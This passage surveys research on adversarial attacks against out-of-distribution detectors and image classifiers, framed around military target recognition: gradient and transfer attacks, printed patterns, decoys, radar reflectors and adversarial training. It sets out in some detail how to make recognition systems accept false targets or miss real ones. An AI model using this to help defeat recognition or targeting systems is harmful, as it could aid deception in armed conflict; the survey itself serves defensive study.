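Chen and colleagues attacked a detector that measures Mahalanobis distance at several layers of the network and combines the results into one probability that the input is familiar. An attacker can follow the gradient of that probability. At 1/255 on CIFAR-10, the AUROC fell from 88.53% to 32.54%, and the share of novel images accepted rose from 31% to 90%. The attack targeted familiar images here too. It ignored one of the detector's preprocessing steps, so a fully adaptive version might do better.

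Chen and colleagues also altered familiar images to fool only the classifier, again at 1/255. The Mahalanobis detector rejected 7.13% of them, only about 2 percentage points more than the 5% of unaltered familiar images that its threshold rejects by design. None of the other detectors they tried rejected more than 13%.

Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a failure. A picture of a dog with an invisible perturbation is still a picture of a dog, so they think an OOD detector should accept it. That definition of the detector's job is reasonable, but it means an operator cannot rely on the detector to flag wrong labels on familiar objects.

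The Mahalanobis score catches some attacks on the classifier. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz and colleagues ran four such attacks against 16 post-hoc detectors, which work on a finished network without retraining it. The attacks started from familiar images and ignored the detector. With PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis distance rejected about 52% of the altered images, while softmax confidence rejected less than 1%. On a network trained on ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, Mahalanobis distance separated clean images from attacked ones with an AUROC of 99.95%, compared with 4% for softmax confidence.

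But on the same ImageNet network, the AUROC dropped to 49% under DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that flips the label. A variant called relative Mahalanobis distance reached 65%. PGD uses its full budget to maximize the classifier's error, which probably makes the features unusual. DeepFool stops near the decision boundary, where the features may still look normal. This could also explain why Chen and colleagues saw so few rejections with a budget of only 1/255.

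The score can reveal a heavy-handed attack on the classifier if the attacker doesn't know about the detector. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that all 16 detectors are inadequate and that only the two Mahalanobis versions partly succeed. Results from Chen and colleagues suggest that those two would do badly against an attacker who targets the detector.

### Large pretrained models

The networks discussed so far are small by current standards, and larger ones are much better at ordinary OOD detection. A common hard test uses CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the novel data. The images in the two sets look alike except for the objects they show. Humans reach an AUROC of about 96% on this test, and a large vision transformer pretrained on millions of images reaches 98%.

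Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, attacked that transformer and a detector built on CLIP, a model trained on images and text that scores how well an image matches a phrase. The detector compares an image's best match among the names of known classes with its best match among the names of novel ones. The attack took 30 white-box steps on each of 128 novel images, with a budget of 1/255, and did not alter the familiar images.

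| Detector | AUROC before the attack | AUROC after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, softmax confidence | 94.3% | 27.5% |
| Transformer, Mahalanobis distance | 98.0% | 41.3% |
| Transformer, relative Mahalanobis distance | 97.1% | 71.8% |
| CLIP, class names | 94.7% | below 10% |

Relative Mahalanobis distance is the input's distance from the nearest class minus its distance from the training data as a whole. It held up best here, but its advantage was much smaller when the novel images were house numbers, where its AUROC fell to 43%, compared with 34% for ordinary Mahalanobis distance. Averaging the scores of two networks also helped. With relative distance, the pair had an AUROC of 79% under attack, compared with about 69% for either network alone, even though the attack targeted the average. Fort doesn't report the share of images accepted at a fixed threshold, which could still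 be very high with an AUROC of 79%.

The attack's success depended heavily on the resolution at which it altered the image. CIFAR images measure 32 by 32 pixels, but the transformer needs 384 by 384, so the software enlarges each image first. In the main test, Fort altered the enlarged image, which has 144 times as many pixel values as the original. When the attack could alter only the original pixels, at the same budget, the AUROC for Mahalanobis distance fell only from 98.0% to 93.1%. This fits the linear example in the previous section, in which the total effect grows with the number of values the attacker can change.

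The relevant figure for a real system depends on whether the attacker can alter the image before or after the software enlarges it. Someone who controls the image file, or the scene in front of the sensor, cannot set the extra pixels that enlarging creates. The 41% therefore overstates the danger for small images that a system scales up, but it may be a fair guide for sensors that record large images. Low resolution gives little protection at larger budgets, since Sehwag and colleagues had great success attacking networks trained on 32-by-32 images.

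### Changes outside the pixel budget

All of these attacks keep every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value, but an attacker may also be able to vary an image in other ways, such as shifting or rotating it. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) searches a range of such variations for the novel images that each detector scores as most familiar. Ten strong detectors all performed notably worse under more than one kind of variation. Three of them were specially trained to resist per-pixel perturbations but were still quite vulnerable to affine changes, which move, rotate or stretch the image.

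The search also showed that some detectors accepted images because of their colour. Three weaker detectors, which learn to model or reconstruct the training images, confidently accepted very blurry pictures with large areas of a single shade. Researchers already knew of this failure, and an attacker could exploit it without computing a gradient.

### Adding a detector of adversarial examples

Sehwag and colleagues tried two well-known methods of checking for tampering as a second safeguard. Feature squeezing simplifies the image, for example by smoothing it and reducing the number of brightness levels, and compares the classifier's outputs before and after. A large difference suggests that the label depends on fine details that an attacker may have added. MagNet uses an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce familiar images, and rejects the input if the reproduction differs too much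 from it.

The attacks were adaptive. Reducing the number of brightness levels makes the gradient useless to the attacker, because a small change to a pixel usually disappears after rounding. The attacker therefore applies the rounding but ignores it when computing the gradient. Against MagNet, the attacker adds the reconstruction error to the loss, so PGD reduces that error while pushing the image toward the chosen label. An attack counted as successful only if the image got past the safeguard and received the chosen label. This is one of the few tests that measure both conditions together.

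With feature squeezing on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 100% of images from every source. Because it had no fixed per-pixel budget, Sehwag and colleagues measured the average size of the change instead. The change was somewhat smaller for unfamiliar ImageNet pictures (1.00) than for familiar CIFAR-10 pictures (1.24), so starting from an unfamiliar object did not make the attack harder. On a network trained on ImageNet, success rates were 85% to 96% for photographs, but only 25% for noise and 3% for handwritten digits.

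Against MagNet on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, the attack succeeded on 90.1% of familiar images and 97.3% of internet photographs. It also succeeded on at least 92% of images from each of the other novel sources except handwritten digits, where the success rate was 18%.

MagNet did far better when the familiar images were handwritten digits. Even with a budget of 0.3 on the 0 to 1 scale, almost ten times larger than 8/255, the attack succeeded on at most 1.2% of novel images and 32% of the digits. The autoencoder had learned to reproduce pale strokes on a black background and was very bad at reproducing anything else. Its error for a novel image was typically about ten times the threshold, and the attacker could not reduce it enough while still getting the chosen label. Darkening the novel images first, so that they had a mostly black background like the digits, raised the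 success rate to as much as 12%.

This may be the most encouraging result for target recognition, because radar images of vehicles are also a fairly narrow category. But a tractor resembles a missile launcher much more closely than a photograph resembles a handwritten digit, so the autoencoder might reproduce the tractor quite well. Sehwag and colleagues did not test radar images. They also did not report a test that combined an OOD detector with a tampering detector, where an attacker would have to fool the classifier and both detectors at once.

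### Attacks through queries

The attacks described so far assume that the attacker has the model. Sehwag and colleagues also attacked a commercial system that they could only query, Clarifai's content moderation service, which classifies images as safe, suggestive, explicit, gore or drugs. They used ten handwritten digits, ten small pictures of clothing and ten images of random noise, all of which the service initially rated as safe.

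The attacker estimates the gradient by slightly changing a random group of pixels, submitting the image and checking how the probabilities change. Repeating this for other groups gives a rough direction for a PGD step. The attack got all 30 images classified as each of the four other classes, with about 3,000 queries on average. In one example, with a budget of 16/255, the service classified the original image as safe with 96% confidence and the altered one as explicit with 90% confidence.

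The test shows that an attacker can choose the label for a novel input without seeing the model. It is weaker evidence about detectors, because Sehwag and colleagues describe no separate OOD detector in the service, and the mean confidence in the chosen class was 0.7. A detector with a threshold of 0.95 would usually reject such inputs, though more queries might have raised the confidence.

The service also returned a probability for every class, and an opponent is unlikely to get thousands of such outputs from an ATR system in the field.

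### Attacks prepared on a substitute

Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley of the US Air Force Research Laboratory argue in *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models* (2023) that large public models make it easy to find a good substitute model for a transfer attack. Few organisations can afford to train such models, so many developers download the same ones, and some use them without further training. An attacker can look up the most popular models and guess which one the target uses.

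Their joint attack targets CLIP. The detector turns the match between a picture and each known class name into softmax probabilities and uses the largest as its score. The attacker starts with an image of random noise and changes it so that its features move towards CLIP's features for the chosen class name and away from the features of the original noise. Moving away from the original noise is not strictly necessary, but it helps the attack transfer to other models. The attacker has to know only one class name and needs no pictures of that class.

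Inkawhich and colleagues made 1,000 such images using two CLIP models. They tested the images on one of those models (white-box) and on a third CLIP model that was not used to make them (transfer). One task was recognising pet breeds, and the other was recognising 20 ImageNet classes.

| Task and access | Received the chosen label | Accepted by the detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, white-box | 100% | 100% | 0.2% |
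| Pets, transfer | 77.8% | 69.4% | 79.6% |
| ImageNet, white-box | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| ImageNet, transfer | 94.0% | 82.6% | 71.6% |

The white-box attack succeeded on every image. The transfer results give separate success rates against the classifier and the detector, but not the share of images that fooled both. These rates imply that the share was between 47% and 69% for pets and between 77% and 83% for the ImageNet classes.

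The images began as noise, which is an important limitation. After the attack they contain some structure, but no recognisable object that the attacker wanted to preserve. Inkawhich and colleagues leave tests that start from ordinary photographs to future work. An opponent who wants a tractor to pass as a launcher has to start from an image of the tractor, and the success rate could be quite different.

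They tested inlier attacks more widely. In these attacks, the attacker alters a familiar picture to push its features away from their original values, without needing any class names. The perturbation budget was 16/255. When the perturbations were made using two CLIP models, the other models in a pool of eight rejected an average of 96% of the pet pictures and 67% of the pictures in a task with 100 ImageNet classes. Perturbations made using only one model were less effective on the ImageNet task, where the best model got 55% of pictures rejected and the worst got 30%.

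Some perturbations carried over to models trained in a different way. DINOv2 learns from images alone. Inkawhich and colleagues altered pet pictures using the two CLIP models, and a system built on DINOv2 rejected 79% of the altered pictures. Another system used the same features but classified each picture by comparing it with its nearest training examples, and it rejected 48%.

In one comparison, a transfer attack needed about twice the budget of a white-box attack to do the same damage. The transfer attacks also worked less well when the target had a different architecture from the substitutes. An ATR system trained from scratch on restricted radar images would presumably be harder to imitate than one that relies on a popular public model, although an opponent with similar radar data could still train a substitute.

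## Can printed patterns and physical decoys do the same?

An opponent in the field usually can't alter the image file, so they have to change the scene in front of the sensor. In a small road test from 2018, a recognition system read printed objects that were not traffic signs as signs of the attacker's choice in about 95% of the frames where it found them. The system discarded low-confidence results, which is the simplest kind of safeguard, but had no separate OOD detector. The main tests on aerial and radar images also lacked one, and they tried to conceal or disguise real targets rather than make false ones appear. An ordinary decoy needs no computed pattern, and if it is good enough, no detector that relies on the same sensor can reject it.

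### What a printed pattern has to survive

Suppose the attacker fixes a printed panel to the roof of the tractor, and a drone photographs it from above. The printer can't reproduce every colour on the attacker's screen. The panel's appearance changes with the sunlight and the drone's position. The camera and its software also blur and resize the picture before the network receives it.

Distance limits how much detail gets through. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, work this out for a panel 2 metres wide with a pattern of 256 by 256 coloured squares. If each image pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, the number of squares per pixel, along each side, is

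256 × 0.056 / 2.0 ≈ 7.2

The panel is about 36 pixels wide in the image, and each pixel averages about 51 squares. This averaging removes most of the fine detail that digital attacks exploit. If every square were 8 brightness steps lighter or darker at random, the average over 51 squares would typically change by only about 1 step. A pattern therefore needs larger blocks of colour to work from this height.

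Colour is a second limit. According to *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), many methods choose colours that are hard to produce with real pigments and textiles. Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, then limited their pattern to colours the printer could produce. They compared it with a pattern whose colours were spread evenly over the digital range. The printable colours worked better against three of six segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel, but worse against several other models. Limiting a pattern to printable colours therefore doesn't reliably protect the network.

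### Optimising for many views at once

A pattern computed for one image often stops working when the image changes slightly. Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018), in *Rogue Signs*, measured this on 1,000 traffic sign images. A standard digital attack succeeded on 96% of them. Random changes in perspective, brightness and size then made about 90% of the successful attacks fail.

The usual remedy, which Sitawarin and colleagues adapted from earlier work by Athalye and colleagues, is called expectation over transformation. The attacker simulates many random changes τ₁, …, τ_B, applies each one to the altered image and minimises the average loss:

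(1/B) Σᵢ F(τᵢ(x + δ))

Here F is the logit loss described earlier, which stays flat once the target logit leads by κ. Without the flat part, a large lead in one view could make up for failures in several others. In the invented example below, the attacker wants the tractor to look like a launcher from three angles. Each number is the launcher logit minus the highest other logit, so a negative number means the classifier gives another label.

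| Pattern | Overhead | From the left | From the right | Average lead | Average with leads capped at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | −2 | −2 | 2.7 | −0.3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

With a plain average, the search selects pattern A, which fails from two of the three angles. With a cap of κ = 3, it selects pattern B, which works from all three.

Sitawarin and colleagues succeeded on 99% of their traffic-sign images with this method, and only 3.6% of those successes failed after the random changes. But the method can only prepare a pattern for changes that the attacker simulates, and simulating more of them doesn't always help. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) found that adding artificial weather during optimisation weakened their patterns, even on test images with artificial weather.

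### Objects that a network read as traffic signs

Sehwag and colleagues report that a traffic-sign classifier gave printed objects from outside its training data the attacker's chosen label 95.2% of the time. The classifier was 98.5% accurate on ordinary test images. The road test comes from *Rogue Signs*, in which Sitawarin and colleagues, with full knowledge of the classifier, started from logos and from plain coloured discs that the attacker could decorate with a shape or a few words. They printed two signs of each kind, along with two altered traffic signs for comparison. A car drove towards the signs at about 10 miles per hour from about 80 feet away, and the system examined every fifth video frame.

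*DARTS* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018), the full version of the paper, reports averages over three runs. The table gives the share of frames in which the classifier chose the attacker's label.

| Printed object | Workshop paper | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Decorated disc | 95.2% | 96.5% |
| Altered logo | 56.6% | 52.5% |
| Altered traffic sign | 95.7% | 92.8% |

These percentages are shares of the frames in which the system found the sign, not shares of signs. At that speed the approach takes about five and a half seconds, which gives roughly 33 examined frames, and neighbouring frames look very similar. The 95.2% therefore describes how consistently two particular discs worked, not how many such discs would work.

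Sitawarin and colleagues also chose which signs to print. They made 180 decorated discs and 140 altered logos on a computer, tested them under simulated changes of view, and printed examples that did well. The effect of this selection is clearest in their black-box test, which used a second network trained on the same data. In the digital version, only 3.3% of the decorated discs got the chosen label, but the best printed disc got it in 97.7% of frames on the road. An attacker who tests many patterns in private and deploys only the best can therefore succeed far more often than the average rate suggests.

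The road system had a basic form of OOD detection. A shape finder located round objects, the classifier labelled them, and the system discarded any label with low confidence, which amounts to thresholding the maximum softmax probability. In one example, the classifier labelled an unaltered logo as a bicycle-crossing sign with a confidence of 0.59, so the system discarded the label. The classifier labelled the altered logo as a stop sign with a confidence of 1.0, and the system accepted that label.

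The computed pattern seems to have affected the discs' labels more than their confidence. Sitawarin and colleagues found that plain coloured discs already received high confidence, but their labels changed with the angle and the light. The decorated discs kept the label the attacker wanted, and their mean confidence over the successful road frames was 0.95. A threshold very close to 1, which Sitawarin and colleagues mention as an option, would presumably have rejected some of these frames.

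They also suggest ignoring any object whose label keeps changing from frame to frame. That could filter out a plain disc or an ordinary logo, but a pattern optimised over many views is meant to produce the same label in all of them.

The road test didn't include a separate OOD detector. Sehwag and colleagues attacked their two OOD detectors only with digital images, so their results don't show how either would respond to a printed sign. An attacker could add the detector's score to the average loss, as in a digital joint attack. The pattern would then have to fool both the classifier and the detector in most views, after printing and blurring. That is probably harder than fooling the classifier alone, but the road test didn't measure how much harder.

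### Hiding real vehicles from above

Most research on physical attacks in aerial images has the opposite aim, which is to hide a real vehicle from an object detector, a network that draws boxes around the objects in a scene. In a system with separate stages, a vehicle that the object detector misses never reaches the classifier or the OOD detector. A successful attack therefore provides little evidence about whether a novel object could get past the OOD detector.

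Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, tried to hide aircraft in satellite and other overhead images using adversarial patches, which cover a small area but can change the pixels there by any amount. Because any patch hides part of the aircraft, they compared each optimised patch with random noise of the same size. The table gives the object finder's average precision, which reflects both the aircraft it finds and its false alarms. Lower figures mean a more successful attack.

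| Patch | Random noise | Optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Large, on the aircraft | 52.3% | 5.6% |
| Small, on the aircraft | 94.0% | 37.8% |
| Large, beside the aircraft | 99.0% | 83.3% |

The small patch covered only 1% of the box around the aircraft. Random noise of that size did very little, so the optimised pattern did more than cover part of the aircraft. But Adhikari and colleagues inserted all the patches digitally. They expected a printed patch to have a similar effect but had not yet tested one.

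Du and colleagues printed their patterns, placed some on car roofs and others on the ground around the cars, and filmed the cars from a building at a height of 40 metres and from a drone at 60 metres. The object finder gives each box an objectness score, its estimate of how likely the box is to contain an object. On a side street, the roof patterns cut the average score to between 20% and 34% of its value for the same car without a pattern. In a car park, the scores of three cars fell to 21%, 51% and 75%.

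Whether such a drop hides the car depends on the detection threshold. A car that starts with a score of 0.9 and keeps 25% of it ends at about 0.23, well below a threshold of 0.5. If it keeps 75%, it ends at about 0.68 and the system still detects it. The videos contain thousands of frames with patterned cars, but they show only three such cars, and the results varied a lot between them.

The digital tests also failed to identify the design that worked best in the physical test. On the side street, patterns around the car reduced the score by 81% in digital tests, compared with 71% for roof patterns. In the physical test, the patterns around the cars were less effective, leaving two cars with 43% and 75% of their original scores.

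The physical test compared cars carrying an optimised pattern only with bare cars, so it doesn't separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering the roof. In the digital tests, random patterns on the roof lowered the score by 29% on the side street and by 51% in the car park, so some of the physical effect may not come from optimisation.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, also report that patterns around the car work best digitally and roof patterns work best physically. Their physical results for roof patterns range from 0.197 to 0.343 of the original score. Du and colleagues' figures for the side street have exactly the same range, and the patterns have the same dimensions, so it would be unsafe to count this as independent confirmation.

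Shrestha and colleagues used stricter controls and found much weaker effects. They subtracted the success rate of a control pattern of the same size from each attack's success rate. Against object detectors, the remaining advantage never exceeded 2.6 percentage points, and most of the apparent success came from having any object on the vehicle. Their physical test with printed decals found no sign that the attack worked, but the results are compatible with a true success rate of up to 13.3%. The test can therefore rule out a large effect from these decals, but not the 12.1% success rate that the simulation predicted.

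Other recent studies work at a smaller scale. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes a test that used a phone to photograph projected images of camouflaged vehicles. The object detector missed every vehicle, but the test used few images. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) describes tests of printed camouflage on 1:24 scale model cars. Such tests include a real camera and real light, but not the height, haze and vibration of a drone flight.

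### Radar and infrared

A printed colour pattern has little effect on a radar image, which records echoes, or a thermal image, which records heat, so an attacker has to change the echoes or the heat instead. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) notes that researchers have extended physical attacks to infrared, multispectral and radar sensors, but that any physical attack is difficult to keep working under realistic conditions.

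For radar, the evidence comes from simulation. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) studies metal reflectors placed on and near a real target to add bright echoes to the image. Earlier simulations assumed that the attacker knew the radar's viewing direction and could aim the reflectors perfectly. Lemeire and colleagues dropped that assumption and optimised the arrangement over many possible directions. With four reflectors and full knowledge of the network, they fooled a standard radar classifier in 69.1% of cases.

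They modelled in detail the reflections and how the radar image forms, but report that nobody has yet demonstrated such an attack on a real radar system. They also point out that people find radar images hard to interpret. An attacker therefore has less need to make the change subtle, because an operator may not recognise a strange bright spot as a trick.

| Test | Setting | Intended effect | OOD detector |
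|---|---|---|---|
| Sitawarin and colleagues | Printed signs filmed from a car | A false sign appears | Confidence threshold only |
| Adhikari and colleagues | Patches inserted into aerial images | Real aircraft disappear | None |
| Du and colleagues | Printed patterns filmed from above | Real cars disappear | None |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Simulation and printed decals | Real vehicles disappear | None |
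| Lemeire and colleagues | Simulated radar images | A real target gets the wrong label | None |

Only the road-sign test resembles the case of the tractor that passes as a launcher, but it took place at close range, and the attacker controlled the whole face of the sign. An aerial attacker may control only a panel a few dozen pixels wide.

### Patterns, decoys and altered targets

Physical deception can involve three quite different objects, and an OOD detector faces a different problem with each.

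- **An optimised pattern** exploits the way a particular network, or a group of similar networks, responds to images. A person who looks at the picture still sees a tractor with a strange panel on its roof.
- **An ordinary decoy** resembles the target itself. A wooden or inflatable launcher may fool a network that its builder knows nothing about, and it may fool a person as well.
- **An altered target** is a real launcher or aircraft that someone has covered or changed so that it no longer looks familiar. This is the physical counterpart of an inlier attack, and the owner benefits if the system rejects the image or fails to find the object.

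A pattern on a real target can also change how a classifier labels it. According to Adhikari and colleagues, patches by Aurdal and colleagues made an image classifier label military vessels as civilian.

With an optimised pattern, the image still contains the information needed to recognise the tractor, so a better detector could in principle reject it. A decoy can rule this out if it produces the same measurements as a real launcher in every channel the sensor records, because any score S computed from those measurements is then the same for both. The decoy is a novel object, but the input is in-distribution, and the classifier labels it a launcher, as it would a real one.

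This also holds for a group of decoys. If their measurements have the same distribution as those of real launchers, a threshold that accepts 95% of the launchers also accepts 95% of the decoys, and the AUROC between the two groups is 50%. More training data or a better score cannot separate the groups any better.

A decoy doesn't have to be perfect. Let d be the total variation distance between the two distributions. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to the same set of measurements. Then any detector that accepts 95% of real launchers satisfies

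P(decoy accepted) ≥ 0.95 − d

If d is 0.10, every such detector accepts at least 85% of the decoys. The value of d depends on both the decoy and the sensor. When a camera is high enough that each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres, it cannot resolve bolts and small hatches, so the builder can ignore them. A thermal camera might reveal that the engine is cold, which is one reason to combine sensors, but the builder may be able to imitate the heat too.

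Sitawarin and colleagues made traffic signs with lenticular printing, the technique behind pictures that change as the viewer moves. Each showed one traffic sign from one height and a different one from another. The classifier correctly labeled whichever sign was visible to the camera, with a confidence of 1.0, but a driver at a different height could have seen the other sign. Because the camera image showed a normal traffic sign, an OOD detector would have had nothing unusual to flag.

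### Wooden launchers and tyres on bombers

Armies have used inflatable vehicles and other decoys since at least the Second World War. In August 2022 the Washington Post reported, citing Ukrainian officials, that wooden replicas of the American HIMARS rocket launcher had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Russian drones had spotted the replicas and sent back their positions. This is good evidence that a replica can pass for a launcher in aerial images, but people may have interpreted those images, so it doesn't show that a recognition network was fooled.

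The best-known altered targets are Russian Tu-95 bombers at Engels air base, which satellite images from 2023 show with car tyres laid across their wings and bodies. A NATO official told CNN at the time that the tyres were probably meant to protect the aircraft against drones. Commentators suggested instead that the tyres might confuse missiles that compare the view ahead with a stored picture. Both were guesses about Russian intentions.

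In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer vision models have difficulty identifying an aircraft with tyres on its wings. The statement came without published error rates, and it doesn't confirm why Russia laid out the tyres or show that they ever caused a weapon to miss.

It is also unclear which stage of image recognition the tyres disrupt. An object finder might miss the aircraft, a classifier might mislabel it, or an OOD detector might reject it as unfamiliar. If the OOD detector rejects the image and a person reviews it, the trick may achieve little, since a person can easily recognise a bomber covered in tyres.

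A visible disguise can also lose its value over time. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that the defender has a significant advantage if the attacker has to act first. Once satellites have photographed the tyres, the defender can add such pictures to the training data, and the disguised aircraft becomes a familiar object. If the attacker instead computes a pattern against the finished network, the defender has no examples of it in advance, and the attacker can keep it hidden until it is needed.

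### Does the change have to be small?

It is reasonable to doubt that computed patterns threaten aerial recognition. Du and colleagues recount that early printed attacks became somewhat less effective when photographed, and that others confirmed this at different angles and distances. Shrestha and colleagues cite a test in which Hartnett and colleagues printed patterns for use against overhead object detectors. They concluded that the attack was much harder than under the conditions of earlier research and that the real threat might be lower. *VFACamou* (2026), a study of camouflage against drones, criticises most earlier work for concentrating on flat images and neglecting real-world conditions. Success in several of the strongest tests also depended on full knowledge of the network.

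Du and colleagues obtained large effects outdoors, so the doubts don't prove that such attacks fail. The sceptical evidence is also mainly about optimised patterns, and gives no reason to think that a wooden replica will stop working when the light changes.

Gilmer and colleagues argue more broadly against judging security by resistance to small changes. They surveyed defences that assume an attacker is given a random image and may change it only slightly. They found no compelling example of a real system where an attacker would have to make the changed image indistinguishable from the original, although subtlety may help.

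Gilmer and colleagues' best-known example is the stop sign. Researchers had put a lot of effort into subtle patterns that make a car misread the sign. Gilmer and colleagues reply that an attacker could cover the sign with a bag or knock it over. This takes no knowledge of machine learning, works in any light and from any angle, and sometimes happens by accident, so a car has to cope with missing signs even if it can withstand every small change to a sign.

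They propose that researchers instead describe what the attacker must preserve. Several of their categories apply to target recognition:

- An opponent who wants to waste the other side's missiles can build any object at all. If a person reviews the images, the object also has to look genuine to that person.
- An opponent who wants to protect a real launcher can cover or repaint it freely, as long as it still works. Gilmer and colleagues make the same point about malware, which can take any form that still does its job.
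- An opponent who wants a particular tractor to be struck has to start from that tractor. The disguise can be large and obvious if nobody checks the picture.

None of these opponents has to keep each pixel within 8/255 of its original value, but they have less freedom than a digital attacker in other ways, because they can't set individual pixels or control the weather or the camera. The changes a physical attacker can make overlap with those a pixel budget allows, but neither set contains the other. The success rate in a digital test, whether high or low, therefore doesn't settle whether an attack will succeed in the field.

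Tests that allow only tiny changes are still useful. If such a change can make the detector accept a tractor, the detector is relying on something other than what makes a launcher look like a launcher. A physical attacker may be able to exploit the same weakness with a larger and coarser pattern. An opponent could also combine the two approaches by adding a computed pattern to a rough replica that already provides most of the resemblance. The pattern would then have to make up less of the difference than one applied to a tractor, so it might still work after losing more detail to printing and distance.

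## Do adversarial training and added noise make detectors hold up?

Adversarial training and added noise both make attacks harder, but detectors that use them still fail often. In one test at 8/255, where the attacker altered both familiar and novel images, four adversarially trained detectors accepted between 81% and 96% of the novel images as familiar. The best version of a defence based on added noise accepted 82% in an easier test, where the attacker altered only the novel images. The reported figures for one design, AROS, are much better, but the attacks used to test it may have been too weak to reveal its failures.

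### Training on familiar images alone

Adversarial training runs an attack inside the training loop. At each step the software alters a training image to raise the classifier's loss as far as the budget allows, then adjusts the network's weights θ to lower the loss on the altered image:

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_‖δ‖≤ε L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

PGD approximates the inner maximum. Every x in this formula belongs to a trained class, so the training does not directly constrain the network's outputs near images from other classes, such as an image of a tractor.

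Sehwag and colleagues attacked a wide residual network that had been adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The attacks used the same budget and started from different kinds of images. The table gives the share of images that the network assigned to the attacker's target class, first when that class was chosen at random and then when it was the class the network had rated least likely.

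| Starting image | Random class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 22.9% | 5.1% |
| ImageNet | 44.9% | 4.9% |
| Internet photographs | 46.3% | 12.2% |
| VOC12 | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 87.9% | 7.1% |
| Handwritten digits | 5.1% | 0% |

Without adversarial training, the attack on the same type of network succeeded every time. The training therefore helped with novel images too, but far less than with familiar ones. The gap was even larger for a network trained on handwritten digits with a budget of 0.3. Attacks starting from digits succeeded 1.5% of the time, compared with at least 95% for those starting from photographs or noise.

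The last column is more encouraging, since the attacker could no longer force whatever label they wanted. That may not help much with the tractor, because "launcher" is probably not the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. The training also reduced accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images to 87.2%, compared with 95.1% for the ordinary network.

Sehwag and colleagues then added a background class, meaning "none of these", to the classifier. They trained it on attacked familiar images with their correct labels and on attacked novel images with the background label. With only 5,000 ImageNet pictures as the novel examples, the success rate of attacks starting from other ImageNet pictures fell from 44.9% to 7.4%. Training on 5,000 VOC12 pictures cut the success rate for ImageNet pictures to 15.8%, so some of the protection carried over between sources. Accuracy on familiar images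 fell by at most 1 percentage point with one source of novel images and by 3.1 points with all four sources together.

An attack in this test counted as successful only if the network gave the image the class the attacker had picked. If the attacker wanted a tractor classified as a launcher and the network classified it as a tank, the attack counted as a failure, even though the system would have accepted the tractor. The 7.4% is therefore a rate for joint attacks, and the rate for outlier attacks could be higher. Sehwag and colleagues also point out that the main difficulty, resisting attacks that start from arbitrary novel inputs, is still unsolved.

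### Training on attacked outliers

Most later defences keep the original classes and extend outlier exposure. They show the network novel images, attack those images during training, and teach the network to stay unsure anyway. The full objective has two parts:

min_θ E_familiar [ max_δ L(x + δ, y; θ) ] + λ E_novel [ max_δ L(x + δ, U; θ) ]

Here U is the uniform distribution, which gives every class the same probability, and λ sets the weight of the second part. With three classes, the loss against U is the average of −log p over the classes. If the network gives a tractor a probability of 1/3 for each class, the loss is log 3 ≈ 1.10, the lowest possible value. If the inner search then finds a change that raises the launcher probability to 0.96 and leaves 0.02 for each of the others, the loss rises to 2.62. The next weight update pushes the network back towards equal probabilities for that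 changed input.

Four well-known defences use some version of this objective:

- **ACET**, by Hein and colleagues, attacks only the outliers. It searches for the most confident point near each one and trains the network to be unsure there.
- **ALOE**, by Chen and colleagues, attacks both familiar and novel images. They tested it with a budget of 1/255 on CIFAR-10.
- **ATOM**, from the same group, selects the most informative outliers from a large collection instead of drawing them at random. It aims to resist outlier attacks only.
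- **RATIO** uses the same objective as ALOE but limits the Euclidean size of the whole change, so the attacker can alter a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

### Retests with a larger budget

Azizmalayeri and colleagues retrained several defences with a budget of 8/255 and attacked the detection score directly. The table gives AUROC averaged over eight sets of novel images, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. The first five rows use softmax confidence as the score. HAT is a form of adversarial training designed to lose less accuracy, and OSAD adds layers meant to remove the perturbation.

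| Defence | No attack | Familiar images attacked | Novel images attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (vision transformer) | 97.5% | 44.8% | 17.2% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial training, familiar images only | 73.5% | 46.2% | 44.2% | 17.4% |
| HAT | 77.0% | 56.0% | 54.8% | 32.5% |
| OSAD | 69.8% | 41.1% | 40.7% | 15.4% |
| ALOE | 84.3% | 66.4% | 53.8% | 28.7% |
| ATOM | 98.3% | 15.6% | 44.7% | 6.7% |
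| ATD | 94.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 69.3% |

Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude that almost all earlier defences do worse than chance. Every earlier defence does so in the last column, where the attacker lowers the scores of familiar images and raises those of novel ones. They note that attacking both kinds of image effectively doubles the attacker's budget.

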